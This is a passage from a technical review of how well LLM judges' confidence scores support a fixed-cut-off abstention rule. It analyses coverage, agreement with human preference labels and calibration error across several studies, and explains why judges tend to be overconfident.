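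Repeating the split 1,000 times also adds no new human labels. Each result is based on between 1,600 and 2,000 accepted pairs, so its average still has a sampling error, which is about 0.7 points for the two RewardBench results near the 10% limit. Those results, 9.4% and 10.3%, are both within one such error of the limit, so either judge could fall on the other side of it in a new sample of pairs. The other ten results are too far above the limit for this to matter.

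### Where the rule came close

In Badshah and colleagues' results, the rule came close to the disagreement limit only when the judge was already close without it. The two best results come from RewardBench, where Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-70B disagreed with people on only 12.0% and 13.4% of all pairs, so the rule had to remove only a few points of disagreement. The rule improved Llama-3.1-70B's agreement more on MT-Bench than on RewardBench, but disagreement on MT-Bench started at 24.5% and ended 8.4 points over the limit.

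A useful abstention rule would reject more pairs on benchmarks where the judge makes more mistakes, but this one hardly did. Llama-3.1-70B accepted 84.5% of pairs on RewardBench and 80.9% on MT-Bench, but its disagreement on the accepted pairs was nearly twice as high on MT-Bench. For Qwen2.5-14B, coverage differed by only 1.5 points across the three benchmarks, while disagreement ranged from 14.0% to 23.1%. A user who saw only the coverage would have had almost no sign that some benchmarks were much harder for the judge than others.

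Overall agreement only partly explains which judges met the target. On RewardBench, Qwen2.5-32B agreed with people slightly more often than Llama-3.1-70B did, yet Qwen missed the target and Llama met it. Qwen did worse because it rarely gave a verdict a confidence score below 0.90, so the rule rejected only 3.6% of its verdicts, compared with 15.5% of Llama's.

The rule also depends on how well the scores rank verdicts that match human preferences above those that don't. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* measured the AUROC of predictive probability for five judges. On HH-RLHF, where the rule never succeeded, AUROC was only 0.53 to 0.55. With scores that close to chance, rejecting the lowest ones is little better than rejecting pairs at random, which leaves agreement unchanged. On Chatbot Arena, where the rule had its highest success rate in that study, AUROC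 was 0.66 to 0.75.

The other two datasets fit this pattern less neatly. AUROC was similar on both, at 0.56 to 0.60 on AlpacaEval and 0.58 to 0.63 on TL;DR, but the rule never succeeded on AlpacaEval and succeeded in up to 31.8% of runs on TL;DR. That may be because the judges agreed with people more often overall on TL;DR, but the study doesn't report overall agreement for these judges.

### What the studies leave unclear

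Jung and colleagues describe heuristic selection only by stating that GPT-4 is the judge and λ is 1−α. They don't name the confidence score, although their study compares several, including one of their own that averages the judge's probabilities over several prompts, each with examples from a different annotator. The manuscript they submitted for review has the same description and the same results.

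The study's own confidence score is unlikely to have produced the reported coverage on TL;DR, where the rule accepted 89.6% of pairs at a cut-off of 0.90. With that score, GPT-4-turbo had an overall agreement of 78.8% and an ECE of 0.039. The mean score can't differ from overall agreement by more than the ECE, so it was at most 0.827. The reported coverage would require a mean of at least 0.858, even if every rejected verdict had the lowest possible score of 0.5. Predictive probability and verbalized confidence both had much larger calibration errors on this dataset, and either could have produced the reported coverage.

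The 42.0% success rate on TL;DR is harder to explain. GPT-4-turbo agreed with people on between 76.0% and 78.8% of all TL;DR pairs, depending on the prompt. With 89.6% coverage, agreement on the accepted pairs could have been at most 84.8% to 87.9%, even if every rejected verdict was wrong. Chance might lift an occasional run above 90%, but it is unlikely to do so in 42% of runs. The two sets of figures may come from different samples of TL;DR. Until someone reproduces it, this result is weak evidence that the rule sometimes works, and the near-zero rates on Chatbot Arena and Auto-J deserve more weight.

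The cascade's reported coverage is lower than that of GPT-4-turbo alone, by 25 points on TL;DR and 15.5 points on Chatbot Arena. With the same scores and cut-off, it should be at least as high, because any pair that GPT-4-turbo would accept is either accepted first by a cheaper judge or reaches GPT-4-turbo and is accepted there. Something besides the cheaper judges must therefore differ between the two baselines. It may be the confidence score, in which case the table doesn't isolate the effect of adding cheaper judges.

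*Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* also names GPT-4 as the judge for heuristic selection, but doesn't list it among the six judge models in its experiments. A single judge with a fixed cut-off also wouldn't give two different results on the same dataset, yet coverage on HH-RLHF, for example, is 72.4% in one result and 81.3% in the other. The researchers most likely applied the rule to each cascade in turn. That would fit the lower success rates listed beside the cascade that starts with Mistral-7B, but the paper doesn't confirm it. Alexkael's README for the study's code, in *MACR*, names the paper but doesn't describe the baseline.

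Only Badshah and colleagues name the score, in a footnote. Their main text describes the rule as accepting a verdict when its uncertainty score exceeds 1−α, which would keep the least certain verdicts. This must be a mistake, since the accepted pairs had lower disagreement than the full set in all 12 results. Their study is the clearest test of the rule because it reports the score, the coverage and the size of every miss.

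### Whether stronger judges would change the result

None of the three studies tested the strongest models available in late 2026, and the newest judge they used was GPT-OSS-120B. A judge that agreed with people more often could bring the rule closer to its target, as happened on RewardBench. But higher agreement can also come with fewer abstentions, as in the comparison between Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, so the rule would need retesting for each new judge.

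On some data, people disagree with one another, which limits how much a better judge can help. Jung and colleagues collected three to five new annotations for each of 600 Chatbot Arena pairs. An average of 90.2% of annotators chose the majority's answer on the pairs their method accepted at a 90% target, compared with 81.5% on the pairs it rejected.

A judge that always picked the majority's answer would match a randomly chosen annotator at those rates. Jung and colleagues report 48.1% coverage for their method at this target on Chatbot Arena. If coverage was similar for the 600 pairs, the ideal judge would match a single annotator on about 86% of all pairs. The real limit may be a little lower, because the majority among so few annotators tends to look larger than it would in a bigger group.

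Each Chatbot Arena label comes from a single visitor, and visitors may differ from the paid annotators in this sample. If visitors disagree with one another about as much as the annotators do, even an excellent judge would have to abstain on a substantial share of Arena pairs to match 90% of the labels. In the tests at that target, the judges abstained on 4% to 19% of the pairs.

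## How can the rule miss its target and still accept most items?

Coverage depends only on the scores, while agreement also depends on the human labels. If nearly all of a judge's scores are close to 1, a cut-off of 0.85 or 0.90 removes few verdicts, and agreement on the rest stays close to the judge's agreement on all pairs.

### How scores crowd near 1

Badshah and colleagues' published averages give a rough idea of how high their judges' scores were. Overall agreement plus the ECE equals the mean score if the judge isn't underconfident in any bin of scores, and is otherwise an upper limit. For Qwen2.5-14B, this sum is 0.986 on MT-Bench, 0.986 on Chatbot Arena and 0.990 on RewardBench, while the judge's agreement with people was 75.2%, 77.9% and 85.0% respectively. If the sums are close to the true means, agreement varied by almost 10 percentage points while the mean score varied by less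 than half a percentage point. That would explain why the rule's coverage was nearly the same on easy and hard benchmarks.

Sun, Sun and Geng (2026) measured crowding directly in *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*. They used yes/no questions and similar classification problems, not preference judgments. For the two models that exposed token probabilities, 65% to 94% of the scores were above 0.99. A cut-off of 0.90 accepts all of those verdicts, even if some are much more reliable than others.

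Verbalized confidence clusters differently, because models tend to write the same few numbers. Across 25 combinations of model and dataset, Sun and colleagues found a median of six distinct confidence levels, and a median of 58% of items shared the most common one. When they asked for three decimal places, the scores ranked items less well in all six combinations they tested.

With so few levels, a small change in the cut-off can have no effect or a very large one. Tian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested 14 models on JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs in which one response is objectively correct. GPT-4.1 was right on 63.1% of all pairs. It gave 38.0% of its verdicts a verbalized score in the top tenth of the scale, and 83.5% of those were right. Widening the range to the top 15% raised coverage to 74.3% and lowered accuracy to 69.2%. By calculation, the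 verdicts added were right only 54% of the time. (The published figures also include any scores at the very bottom of the scale, but a judge that picks the better of two responses has little reason to give those.)

A user applying heuristic selection to GPT-4.1 would therefore miss both the 90% and the 85% target, with very different coverage at each. The miss is much larger at 85%, where the rule accepts most of the verdicts.

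High coverage doesn't prove that a judge is unreliable, either. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026), a judge decided which of two stories was more similar to a reference story and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. It chose 5 for 69 items, which was most of them, and agreed with the annotators on 92.8% of those. When it chose 2 or 3, its agreement was no better than chance. The scores were therefore useful even though most were at the top of the scale, but human labels were needed to establish that.

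### The ceiling on agreement

Let a be the judge's agreement on all pairs, κ the coverage, g the agreement on accepted pairs and r the agreement on rejected pairs. Every pair is either accepted or rejected, so

a = κg + (1−κ)r.

The best case for the rule is that every rejected verdict was wrong, which makes r zero. Agreement on the accepted pairs therefore has a ceiling:

g ≤ a ÷ κ.

When Jung and colleagues tested the rule on Chatbot Arena, this ceiling was at most 82.5%, so the rule could not reach the 85% target. It rejected 4.8% of the pairs, but reaching the target would have required rejecting at least 7.6%, with every rejection correct.

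No real score rejects only wrong verdicts. Rearranging the first equation shows how much the rule gains from its rejections:

g − a = ((1−κ) ÷ κ) × (a − r).

A rule that accepts nearly every pair can't improve agreement much, even when its rejections are sensible. Suppose a judge agrees with people on 75% of all pairs and on 50% of the pairs that the rule rejects. If the rule accepts 95% of pairs, agreement on those pairs is higher than on all pairs by (0.05 ÷ 0.95) × 0.25, or 1.3 percentage points. The gain is 6.3 points if the rule accepts 80% of pairs, and 15 points if it accepts 62.5%, which brings agreement to 90%.

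### The TL;DR result that does not fit

On TL;DR the ceiling is about 88%, which conflicts with the 42.0% success rate that Jung and colleagues reported on that dataset for a 90% target. The two figures may come from different pairs, but different handling of ties is unlikely to explain the conflict.

The overall agreement comes from pairs without ties, but the study doesn't state which pairs it used for the success rates. Including ties would probably make the conflict worse, because a judge that must answer A or B can't match a tie. To average 90% agreement on accepted verdicts at the reported coverage of 89.6%, GPT-4-turbo would have needed overall agreement of at least 80.6% if every rejected verdict was wrong, or about 86% if half of them were right. Yet the study describes its own method as outperforming GPT-4 at 80% agreement on TL;DR, which suggests that GPT-4 was below 80% on these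 pairs too.

Chance could also lift some runs above the target if the test sets were small. But even if true agreement were at the 88% ceiling, the test sets would have to contain as few as about 50 accepted verdicts for 42% of runs to succeed. The study gives the size of the calibration set (500 pairs) but not of the test set, so the published figures aren't enough to tell whether chance explains the result.

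### What the rule rejects

The first equation also gives the share of rejected verdicts that were wrong, which none of the three studies of the rule reports. For Qwen2.5-14B on MT-Bench, 248 of every 1,000 verdicts disagreed with the human label. The rule accepted 953 of them, of which 23.1%, or about 220, were wrong. The other 28 wrong verdicts were among the 47 it rejected, so about 59% of the rejected verdicts were wrong.

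The table repeats this calculation for all 12 of Badshah and colleagues' results. The figures are calculated from published averages. Rounding in those averages could shift the Qwen judges' figures by one to three points, because the rule rejected so few of their verdicts.

| Judge | MT-Bench: rejected verdicts that were wrong | RewardBench | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44% | 51% | 48% |
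| Qwen2.5-14B | 59% | 45% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 45% | 58% | 49% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 50% | 35% | 43% |

Most of these rates are close to what guessing would produce, so a user loses little by discarding the rejected verdicts. The accepted verdicts were wrong only 9% to 25% of the time, so the scores do help show which verdicts to trust. The rule missed its target because its cut-off was too low and it rejected too few verdicts.

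### A misplaced cut-off or a poor ordering

The rule can fail because the cut-off is too low or because the scores rank the verdicts poorly. Raising the cut-off solves the first problem, though the rule then accepts fewer items. It hardly improves agreement when the ranking is poor, because it discards right and wrong verdicts in similar proportions.

Badshah and colleagues' results help to separate the two, because they also tested a cut-off chosen on labelled data, using the same predictive probabilities. The order of the verdicts is therefore identical in both tests, and only the cut-off differs. These are the results on MT-Bench, where the limit on disagreement was 10%:

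| Judge | AUROC | Coverage, cut-off 0.90 | Disagreement | Coverage, chosen cut-off | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.66 | 90.7% | 25.1% | 10.2% | 11.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.70 | 95.3% | 23.1% | 56.6% | 12.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.71 | 93.3% | 20.0% | 42.6% | 10.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.74 | 80.9% | 18.4% | 39.6% | 10.2% |

For the three larger judges, moving the cut-off reduced disagreement by almost half and still kept about 40% to 57% of the verdicts, so most of the rule's miss came from where the cut-off was set. Qwen2.5-7B also had a poorly placed cut-off. Moving it brought disagreement close to the limit, but the scores ranked the verdicts so weakly that only a tenth of them remained.

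All the verdicts that the new cut-off removed had scores of at least 0.90. For Qwen2.5-14B, roughly 39% of them were wrong, again calculated from the averages.

On some data, no cut-off would have let the rule reach its target. In *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, heuristic selection never reached its 85% target on either AlpacaEval or HH-RLHF, but the reasons appear to differ. When the researchers used labelled data to choose cut-offs on predictive probability, for a cascade starting with Llama3-8B, the success rate on AlpacaEval rose to 86.9%, with coverage of 37.6%. On HH-RLHF it stayed at zero, even though coverage fell to 58.6%. AUROC there was barely above 0.5, so the scores did little to separate judgements that agreed with humans from those that didn't. This comparison is less clean than the one on MT-Bench, because the study doesn't name the score that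 heuristic selection used.

Scores crowded near 1 can make a good ordering look useless if the user tries only round numbers as cut-offs. Using cut-offs about 0.005 apart, Sun and colleagues found that the highest coverage that kept GPT-4o-mini's error rate within 5% was only 0% to 5%. After they applied a formula that spreads out the scores near 1 without changing their order, the same cut-offs gave coverage of 63% to 75%. The formula would not have helped a user who could set the cut-off with unlimited precision, because the reliable verdicts were already at the top of the ranking. The cut-offs needed to separate them lay between the last few steps below 1.

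With other judges, the scores for right and wrong verdicts overlap too much for a cut-off to separate them well. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) studied a panel of LLM judges that sometimes ruled for or against a claim when its instructions provided for a verdict that took neither side. The panel's mean confidence was 0.902 in 28 such cases and 0.933 in 78 cases where it correctly took a side. The difference was statistically clear, but 16 of the 28 wrong verdicts still scored 0.90 or more. A cut-off of 0.95 would have removed all but two of the wrong verdicts, along with many of the correct ones, whose mean score was below 0.95.

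The task can also affect the ordering. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) studies judges that pick one response from several, and scores each choice by the margin by which one option leads. The median scores of right and wrong choices differed by 0.06 at first, and by 0.92 after the method narrowed the options to a shortlist. These margins are not probabilities, so the figures aren't comparable with the gap of 0.031 in the panel's confidence.

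### What a user can check

A user always knows the coverage, which, together with one estimate of the judge's overall agreement with humans, is often enough to show that the rule has missed its target.

If agreement divided by coverage is below the target, the target is out of reach. A stricter check assumes that half the rejected verdicts are right, as they roughly were in Badshah and colleagues' tests. The estimated agreement on accepted pairs is then

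(a − 0.5 × (1−κ)) ÷ κ.

For 10 of those 12 results, this formula is within 0.6 percentage points of the measured agreement. The exceptions are Llama-3.1-70B on Chatbot Arena and RewardBench, where it is too high by 1.6 and 2.7 points. The formula works well mainly because the rule rejected so few verdicts that their exact quality hardly mattered.

Under the same assumption, the rule can reach a target t only if coverage is at most (a − 0.5) ÷ (t − 0.5). The table gives this limit for several levels of overall agreement.

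| Overall agreement | Highest coverage for an 85% target | Highest coverage for a 90% target |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 57% | 50% |
| 75% | 71% | 63% |
| 80% | 86% | 75% |
| 85% | 100% | 88% |

A user who wants 90% agreement from a judge with 75% overall agreement should therefore be suspicious of any coverage much above 63%.

Passing these checks doesn't show that the rule has worked. On JudgeBench, Llama-3.3-70B was right on 42.0% of all pairs and gave 43.1% of its verdicts a score in the top tenth of the scale. These figures put the ceiling at 97%, above a 90% target, but Tian and colleagues found that only 53.6% of the high-scoring verdicts were right. The stricter formula doesn't help either, because a judge that is wrong more than half the time doesn't fit its assumption.

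The estimate of overall agreement must also come from pairs similar to the ones being judged. Llama-3.1-70B agreed with people on 86.6% of RewardBench pairs but only 75.5% of MT-Bench pairs, so a user who applied the RewardBench figure to MT-Bench would overestimate agreement by 11.1 percentage points.

These checks are the best a user can do with only a published figure. A user who can label some pairs can measure agreement on the accepted ones directly. At 95% coverage, the judge would accept about 190 of 200 randomly chosen pairs. If it agreed with people on 80% of those, the standard error would be about 3 points, small enough to reveal a 10-point miss but not a 2-point one.

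## Why are judges more confident than their agreement with people warrants?

Measurements from 2024 to 2026 show that judges' confidence scores are usually higher than their rate of agreement with people. A judge whose scores crowd near 1 would suit heuristic selection if almost all its verdicts matched people's, but the same measurements show that they don't. Several causes probably contribute to this overconfidence. Researchers have observed some in LLM judges, but others only in models answering questions with known answers.

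### How large the error is

In 2024, Jung and colleagues measured the ECE of three judges on pairs without ties.

| Judge | Dataset | Agreement | ECE, predictive probability | ECE, verbalized confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | AlpacaEval | 72.4% | 0.217 | 0.215 |
| GPT-4-turbo | TL;DR | 76.0% | 0.196 | 0.194 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | AlpacaEval | 64.4% | 0.293 | 0.306 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | TL;DR | 66.7% | 0.228 | 0.211 |
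| Mistral-7B | AlpacaEval | 61.8% | 0.374 | 0.414 |
| Mistral-7B | TL;DR | 66.1% | 0.306 | 0.335 |

They report that both kinds of score were consistently overconfident. If all of Mistral-7B's calibration error on AlpacaEval was overconfidence, its predictive probability averaged 0.99 for verdicts that matched people's 62% of the time. Even GPT-4-turbo's ECE was about 0.2, or 20 points, which is twice what heuristic selection can tolerate at a 90% target. However, that 10-point limit applies only to accepted verdicts, and the ECE covers all verdicts.

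Badshah and colleagues found errors of similar size in the predictive probabilities of newer open-weight judges. They tested only the two smaller judges on JudgeBench and on PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of preferences between responses to safety-related prompts.

| Judge | RewardBench | Chatbot Arena | MT-Bench | PKU-SafeRLHF | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.210 | 0.218 | 0.239 | 0.268 | 0.335 |
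| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.140 | 0.207 | 0.234 | 0.261 | 0.367 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.107 | 0.201 | 0.198 | – | – |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.092 | 0.138 | 0.185 | – | – |

On the first three benchmarks, verbalized confidence had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than predictive probability in 10 of 12 cases, though it barely separated right verdicts from wrong ones. Some verbalized scores must also have been too low. Qwen2.5-32B agreed with people on 88.1% of RewardBench pairs and had an ECE of 0.213, so if every score had been too high, the mean score would have been 1.09, above the maximum of 1.

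Tian and colleagues studied models available in 2025, using JudgeBench's objectively correct answers instead of human preferences. The table shows verbalized confidence for seven of their 14 models. The last column is the sum of accuracy and ECE, which is the highest mean confidence the judge could have had.

| Judge | Accuracy | ECE | Mean confidence, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 77.4% | 0.118 | 89% |
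| DeepSeek-R1 | 76.9% | 0.121 | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.3% | 0.180 | 82% |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.1% | 0.264 | 90% |
| GPT-4o | 49.7% | 0.393 | 89% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 42.0% | 0.474 | 89% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 20.3% | 0.742 | 95% |

Accuracy varied widely, but for 13 of the 14 models the limit on mean confidence in the last column would lie between 82% and 95%. If these limits are close to the true means, the better judges had smaller errors mainly because they were right more often, rather than because they were much less confident. Four models were right on 42% of pairs or fewer, which is worse than guessing between two responses, so some of their error may come from how the study scored verdicts.

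Changing the type of score didn't improve GPT-4o's calibration. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.451 with token probabilities and 0.471 when the score was the share of ten repeated answers that agreed.

*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (October 2026) tested the verbalized confidence of Muse-Glimmer-30B, a recent open-weight model from Meta, on five preference datasets. The researchers grouped response pairs by their order, their relative length and whether either response came from the judge's own model family. They found strong evidence of miscalibration in nine of the 14 combinations of dataset and grouping. Their test counts scores that are too low as well as too high, so it doesn't show how much of the error was overconfidence.

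In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) asked judges for the probability that a single answer was correct. They measured the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between that probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Eight small open-weight judges averaged 0.414, which is worse than the 0.25 a judge would get by giving a probability of 0.5 every time, regardless of the answer.

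*Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) says LLM judges are known to be overconfident, citing Jung and Tian. The later measurements mostly support this, but the size of the error depends heavily on the judge and the data.

### The score is not a prediction about people

The calculation of predictive probability doesn't use human judgments, so the result can equal the chance that a person agrees with the judge only if training or luck has made the two match.

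In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) want a judge to estimate the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers response B. They argue that developers usually train judges to give a single verdict, such as the majority's, and that a probability extracted from such a judge is generally not calibrated because the judge wasn't trained to match the spread of human preferences.

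They tested this by training two models to output that probability directly, with a reward based on the Brier score. ECE fell from 0.129 with the original token probabilities to 0.088 for Gemma-2-9B, and from 0.210 to 0.102 for Qwen2.5-7B. However, rescaling Gemma's original probabilities with a single number reduced its ECE to 0.083 without retraining. The experiment supports the argument, but it didn't use human preferences, because Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, simulated the annotators by playing different personas.

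When the judge writes out its reasoning before the verdict, the probability of the final letter measures something narrower still. By then the reasoning has usually settled the answer. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) found that the token giving the decision merely extracts the conclusion from the reasoning and carries no information about uncertainty. For a pair x and a piece of reasoning r, the overall probability of the verdict A is

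p(A | x) = Σ p(r | x) × p(A | x, r),

summed over all the reasoning the model might have written. Suppose seven in ten pieces of reasoning lead to A with a probability of 0.99, and the other three lead to B with the same probability. The overall probability of A is then about 0.70, but a user who reads the score from one answer sees 0.99. This can't explain the results from Badshah and colleagues, who told their judges to answer without any reasoning.

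Verbalized confidence is even more loosely connected to agreement. In *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, Lail (2026) asked OpenAI's gpt-5.6-terra to predict the results of rolling weighted three-sided dice from written descriptions, and to state its confidence from 0 to 100. Its average confidence was 90.9 when the description contained no information about the weighting and 0.4 when it contained a weak hint, although the predictions were about equally wrong in both cases.

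Instructions unrelated to the item being judged can also change a judge's stated confidence. In *Judging with Personality and Confidence*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) told five models to adopt different personalities while rating how relevant documents were to a search. The distribution of stated confidence changed with the personality, and telling models to act with low conscientiousness reduced overconfidence.

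A judge's score is often higher than its chance of agreeing with people, partly because the score is the larger of two probabilities. On a pair that divides people evenly, an error in either direction therefore makes the score too high. If the model gives A a probability of 0.7, it chooses A, and if it gives A 0.3, it chooses B. The score is 0.7 in both cases, but either choice matches only half the people. This effect is strongest on close pairs and can't by itself explain average scores near 0.99.

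### People disagree about which response is better

When 70% of people prefer response A, the calibrated score for a verdict of A is 1 if the verdict is compared with the majority's label and 0.70 if it is compared with a single person's, so no one score can be calibrated for both.

The difference remains when the judge makes mistakes. Suppose it picks the majority's choice with probability m, and a share q of people belong to the majority. Its chance of matching a random annotator is

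mq + (1−m)(1−q).

With m = 0.90 and q = 0.70, the judge's expected agreement with a single label is 0.66. A confidence score of 0.90 would be perfectly calibrated against majority labels but 24 points too high against single labels.

A majority label from a small panel only partly removes the problem. If 70% of all people prefer A, three randomly chosen annotators will still produce a majority for B about 22% of the time. A judge that correctly chose A would then count as wrong.

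On Chatbot Arena, where each label comes from one visitor, disagreement among people could account for much of the gap between a judge's confidence and its agreement with them. Qwen2.5-14B's mean confidence score there was up to 0.986, about 21 points above its agreement with people. By the earlier rough estimate, a judge that always chose the majority's answer would match a single annotator on about 86% of Arena pairs. With Qwen's scores, that judge would still be overconfident by about 13 points. The other 8 points would come from Qwen's own mistakes.

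Jung and colleagues provide some direct evidence that a judge's confidence can be lower where humans disagree. Their annotators agreed with one another less on the pairs where the method abstained (0.815) than on those it accepted (0.902). This difference was statistically significant, but differences in the responses' relative length and shared wording were not. The method used a confidence score the researchers developed, Simulated Annotators, so the result doesn't show that ordinary scores respond to disagreement in the same way.

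Disagreement among people can't fully explain the overconfidence. GPT-4-turbo had an ECE of 0.196 on TL;DR even though each label was the majority vote of several annotators. The judges in Tian's study were also overconfident on JudgeBench, where the labels don't depend on human opinion.

Lail separated human disagreement from the judge's own ignorance more directly, using ChaosNLI, a dataset of 3,113 sentence pairs. For each pair, 100 annotators labelled whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. gpt-5.6-terra had to predict how the annotators' answers would divide, rather than choose one label, so a judge that correctly predicted an even split would have no error.

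Lail added up the absolute differences between the predicted and actual shares, which gives a distance from 0 to 2. Two halves of the annotator panel differed by 0.158 on average. The judge's predictions were off by about three times as much, while its average stated confidence was above 90 out of 100. The judge was overconfident about how much people disagreed and about which answer they would choose.

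### The order of the responses can produce confident errors

A judge with position bias tends to favour the first response, or the second, regardless of content. Suppose a judge sees one pair in both orders and each time gives the first response a probability of 0.95. Its verdict changes when the responses swap places, so exactly one of the two verdicts matches the human label, but its confidence score is 0.95 for both.

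A modest number of such pairs can cause a large gap between confidence and agreement. Suppose 20% of pairs behave this way, with 50% agreement, and the judge is perfectly calibrated at 0.95 on the rest. Overall agreement is then 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 50% = 86%, while the mean score is still 0.95, 9 points too high. Randomising the order, as Badshah and colleagues did, stops the bias from favouring one model across the dataset, but it doesn't lower the score on any individual pair.

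Averaging each judge's probabilities over both orders reduced ECE in all 12 main comparisons, by 13% to 50%. This is good evidence that sensitivity to order contributes to overconfidence. It is less clear how much of that sensitivity is a consistent preference for one position, because averaging also lowers the confidence score when a verdict is simply unstable. At least half of the calibration error remained after averaging.

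Position bias also varies between judges and datasets. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* found no strong evidence of it in Muse-Glimmer-30B on RewardBench. Length was a larger problem for that judge on PKU-SafeRLHF. After averaging over both answer orders, the calibration error in the worst length group was still about 19%, compared with 5.6% after a correction that used labelled data.

The labels may explain part of this overconfidence. The prompts in PKU-SafeRLHF concern safety, but the researchers counted the more helpful response as the correct one, so a judge that confidently preferred a safer but less helpful response would be marked wrong. According to the study, its groups show where errors occur, but not whether the length or source of a response causes them.

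### Training after the base model sharpens probabilities

Developers first train a language model to predict text, which produces a base model. They then train it to follow instructions and give responses people prefer, often with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The first stage encourages calibrated probabilities, but the later training can undo that calibration.

As a simplified example, suppose A is the correct next token 70% of the time and B the other 30%, and the model gives A a probability of p. Training the model to predict text maximises the average log probability of the correct token, 0.7 ln p + 0.3 ln(1−p), which is highest at p = 0.7. Reinforcement learning that gives one point for a correct answer maximises 0.7p + 0.3(1−p) = 0.3 + 0.4p, which is highest at p = 1. The model earns the most reward by always choosing the more likely answer, so its probability no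 longer shows how much more likely that answer is.

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) reported that their RLHF models appeared very poorly calibrated. They attributed this to reinforcement learning concentrating probability on the behaviour that gets the most reward. Dividing the models' log probabilities by a "temperature" of 2.5 and rescaling them largely fixed the problem on three evaluations.

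With two labels, that correction lowers a score of 0.95 to 0.76, and only raw scores above 0.996 stay above 0.90. If an LLM judge needed the same correction, heuristic selection at 0.90 would wrongly accept every verdict with a raw score between 0.90 and 0.996.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) tested three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one trained on example responses, and one trained on example responses and then on preferences, using direct preference optimization. Only the preference-trained version was significantly miscalibrated. This is the most specific evidence that preference training harms calibration, because the model was still fairly well calibrated before that step.

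*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of six open-weight models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The base models had an expected calibration error (ECE) between 0.04 and 0.10, while the tuned models in their usual chat format had an ECE between 0.11 and 0.42. Tuning raised ECE by 13.1 percentage points on average and the chat format raised it by another 2.7, even though both improved accuracy. Instruction tuning combines several kinds of training, so this comparison can't show which kind raised the error.

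Chat models were also more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when the same answer came from the user. The average difference was 16 to 27 points, depending on how the researchers asked for confidence. A judge that gives a verdict and then rates its confidence is rating its own answer, so the same effect could raise its verbalized scores. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues didn't test for this effect in preference judgments.

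*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) suggests that benchmarks also encourage overconfidence. Most give no more credit for "I don't know" than for a wrong answer, so training models for high scores rewards confident guessing.

Training signals other than preferences can also raise confidence. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) studied reinforcement learning on mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. The models were already overconfident, with an ECE above 0.3, and the training made them more overconfident. Yet some of the best-calibrated judges in Tian's study, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, were trained to reason before answering. They were also among the most accurate, which may have offset any increase in confidence.

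Strong evidence shows that later training harms calibration on questions with known answers. This is also a plausible explanation for overconfidence in LLM judges, but none of these experiments compared the same judge's scores with human preferences before and after preference training.

### Ties and new tasks change what a score means

Ties can widen the gap between a judge's confidence and its agreement with people in ordinary use, where people often find two responses equally good. Suppose a judge gives A a probability of 0.60, B 0.10 and a tie 0.30, and these probabilities are accurate. If the software discards the tie and rescales the other two, the score for A becomes 0.86. That score is correct for pairs on which people choose a winner, but 26 percentage points too high if a human tie counts as disagreement. Ties can't explain the preference results in the first two tables, because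 both studies removed them.

Letting the judge answer "tie" may not solve the problem. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced one option in multiple-choice questions with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration became much worse. Even their largest model chose that option too rarely, and showing it 20 worked examples didn't help. A judge might underuse "tie" in the same way, but the experiment didn't involve ties.

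The evidence is clearer that the relation between score and agreement changes with the task. Qwen2.5-14B agreed with the labels on 85.0% of RewardBench pairs and 60.0% of JudgeBench pairs. Its mean predictive probability was at most 0.990 on RewardBench and 0.967 on JudgeBench. If the means were close to those limits, confidence fell by about 2 percentage points while agreement fell by 25. The expected calibration error rose from 0.140 to 0.367.

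Knowing the judge's overall agreement on the new task isn't enough to correct this. Suppose half of a judge's verdicts score 0.95 and half score 0.65. On one task, these groups agree with people 95% and 65% of the time, while on another, both agree 80% of the time. The scores and the overall agreement (80%) are the same on both tasks, but a cut-off of 0.90 gives 95% agreement on the first and 80% on the second. Afrin and Shihab prove a more extreme case, where the same scores and the same change in accuracy can occur with a calibration error of either 0 or 0.5.

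They also tested whether a correction fitted on one task worked on another, using 13 judges and eight tasks that included mathematics, coding and summarisation. A common correction did harm in 34% of transfers, compared with 9% for a simpler one fitted on 16 labels from the new task. The labels came mostly from fixed rules for checking answers, so the rates might differ for human preferences.

A new task can also make confidence scores too low. Kadavath and colleagues trained a model to predict whether it could answer trivia questions, and its predictions were well calibrated on other trivia. On different kinds of questions, its predictions were often poorly calibrated, and mostly too low.

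### Why calibration on multiple-choice questions doesn't settle the matter

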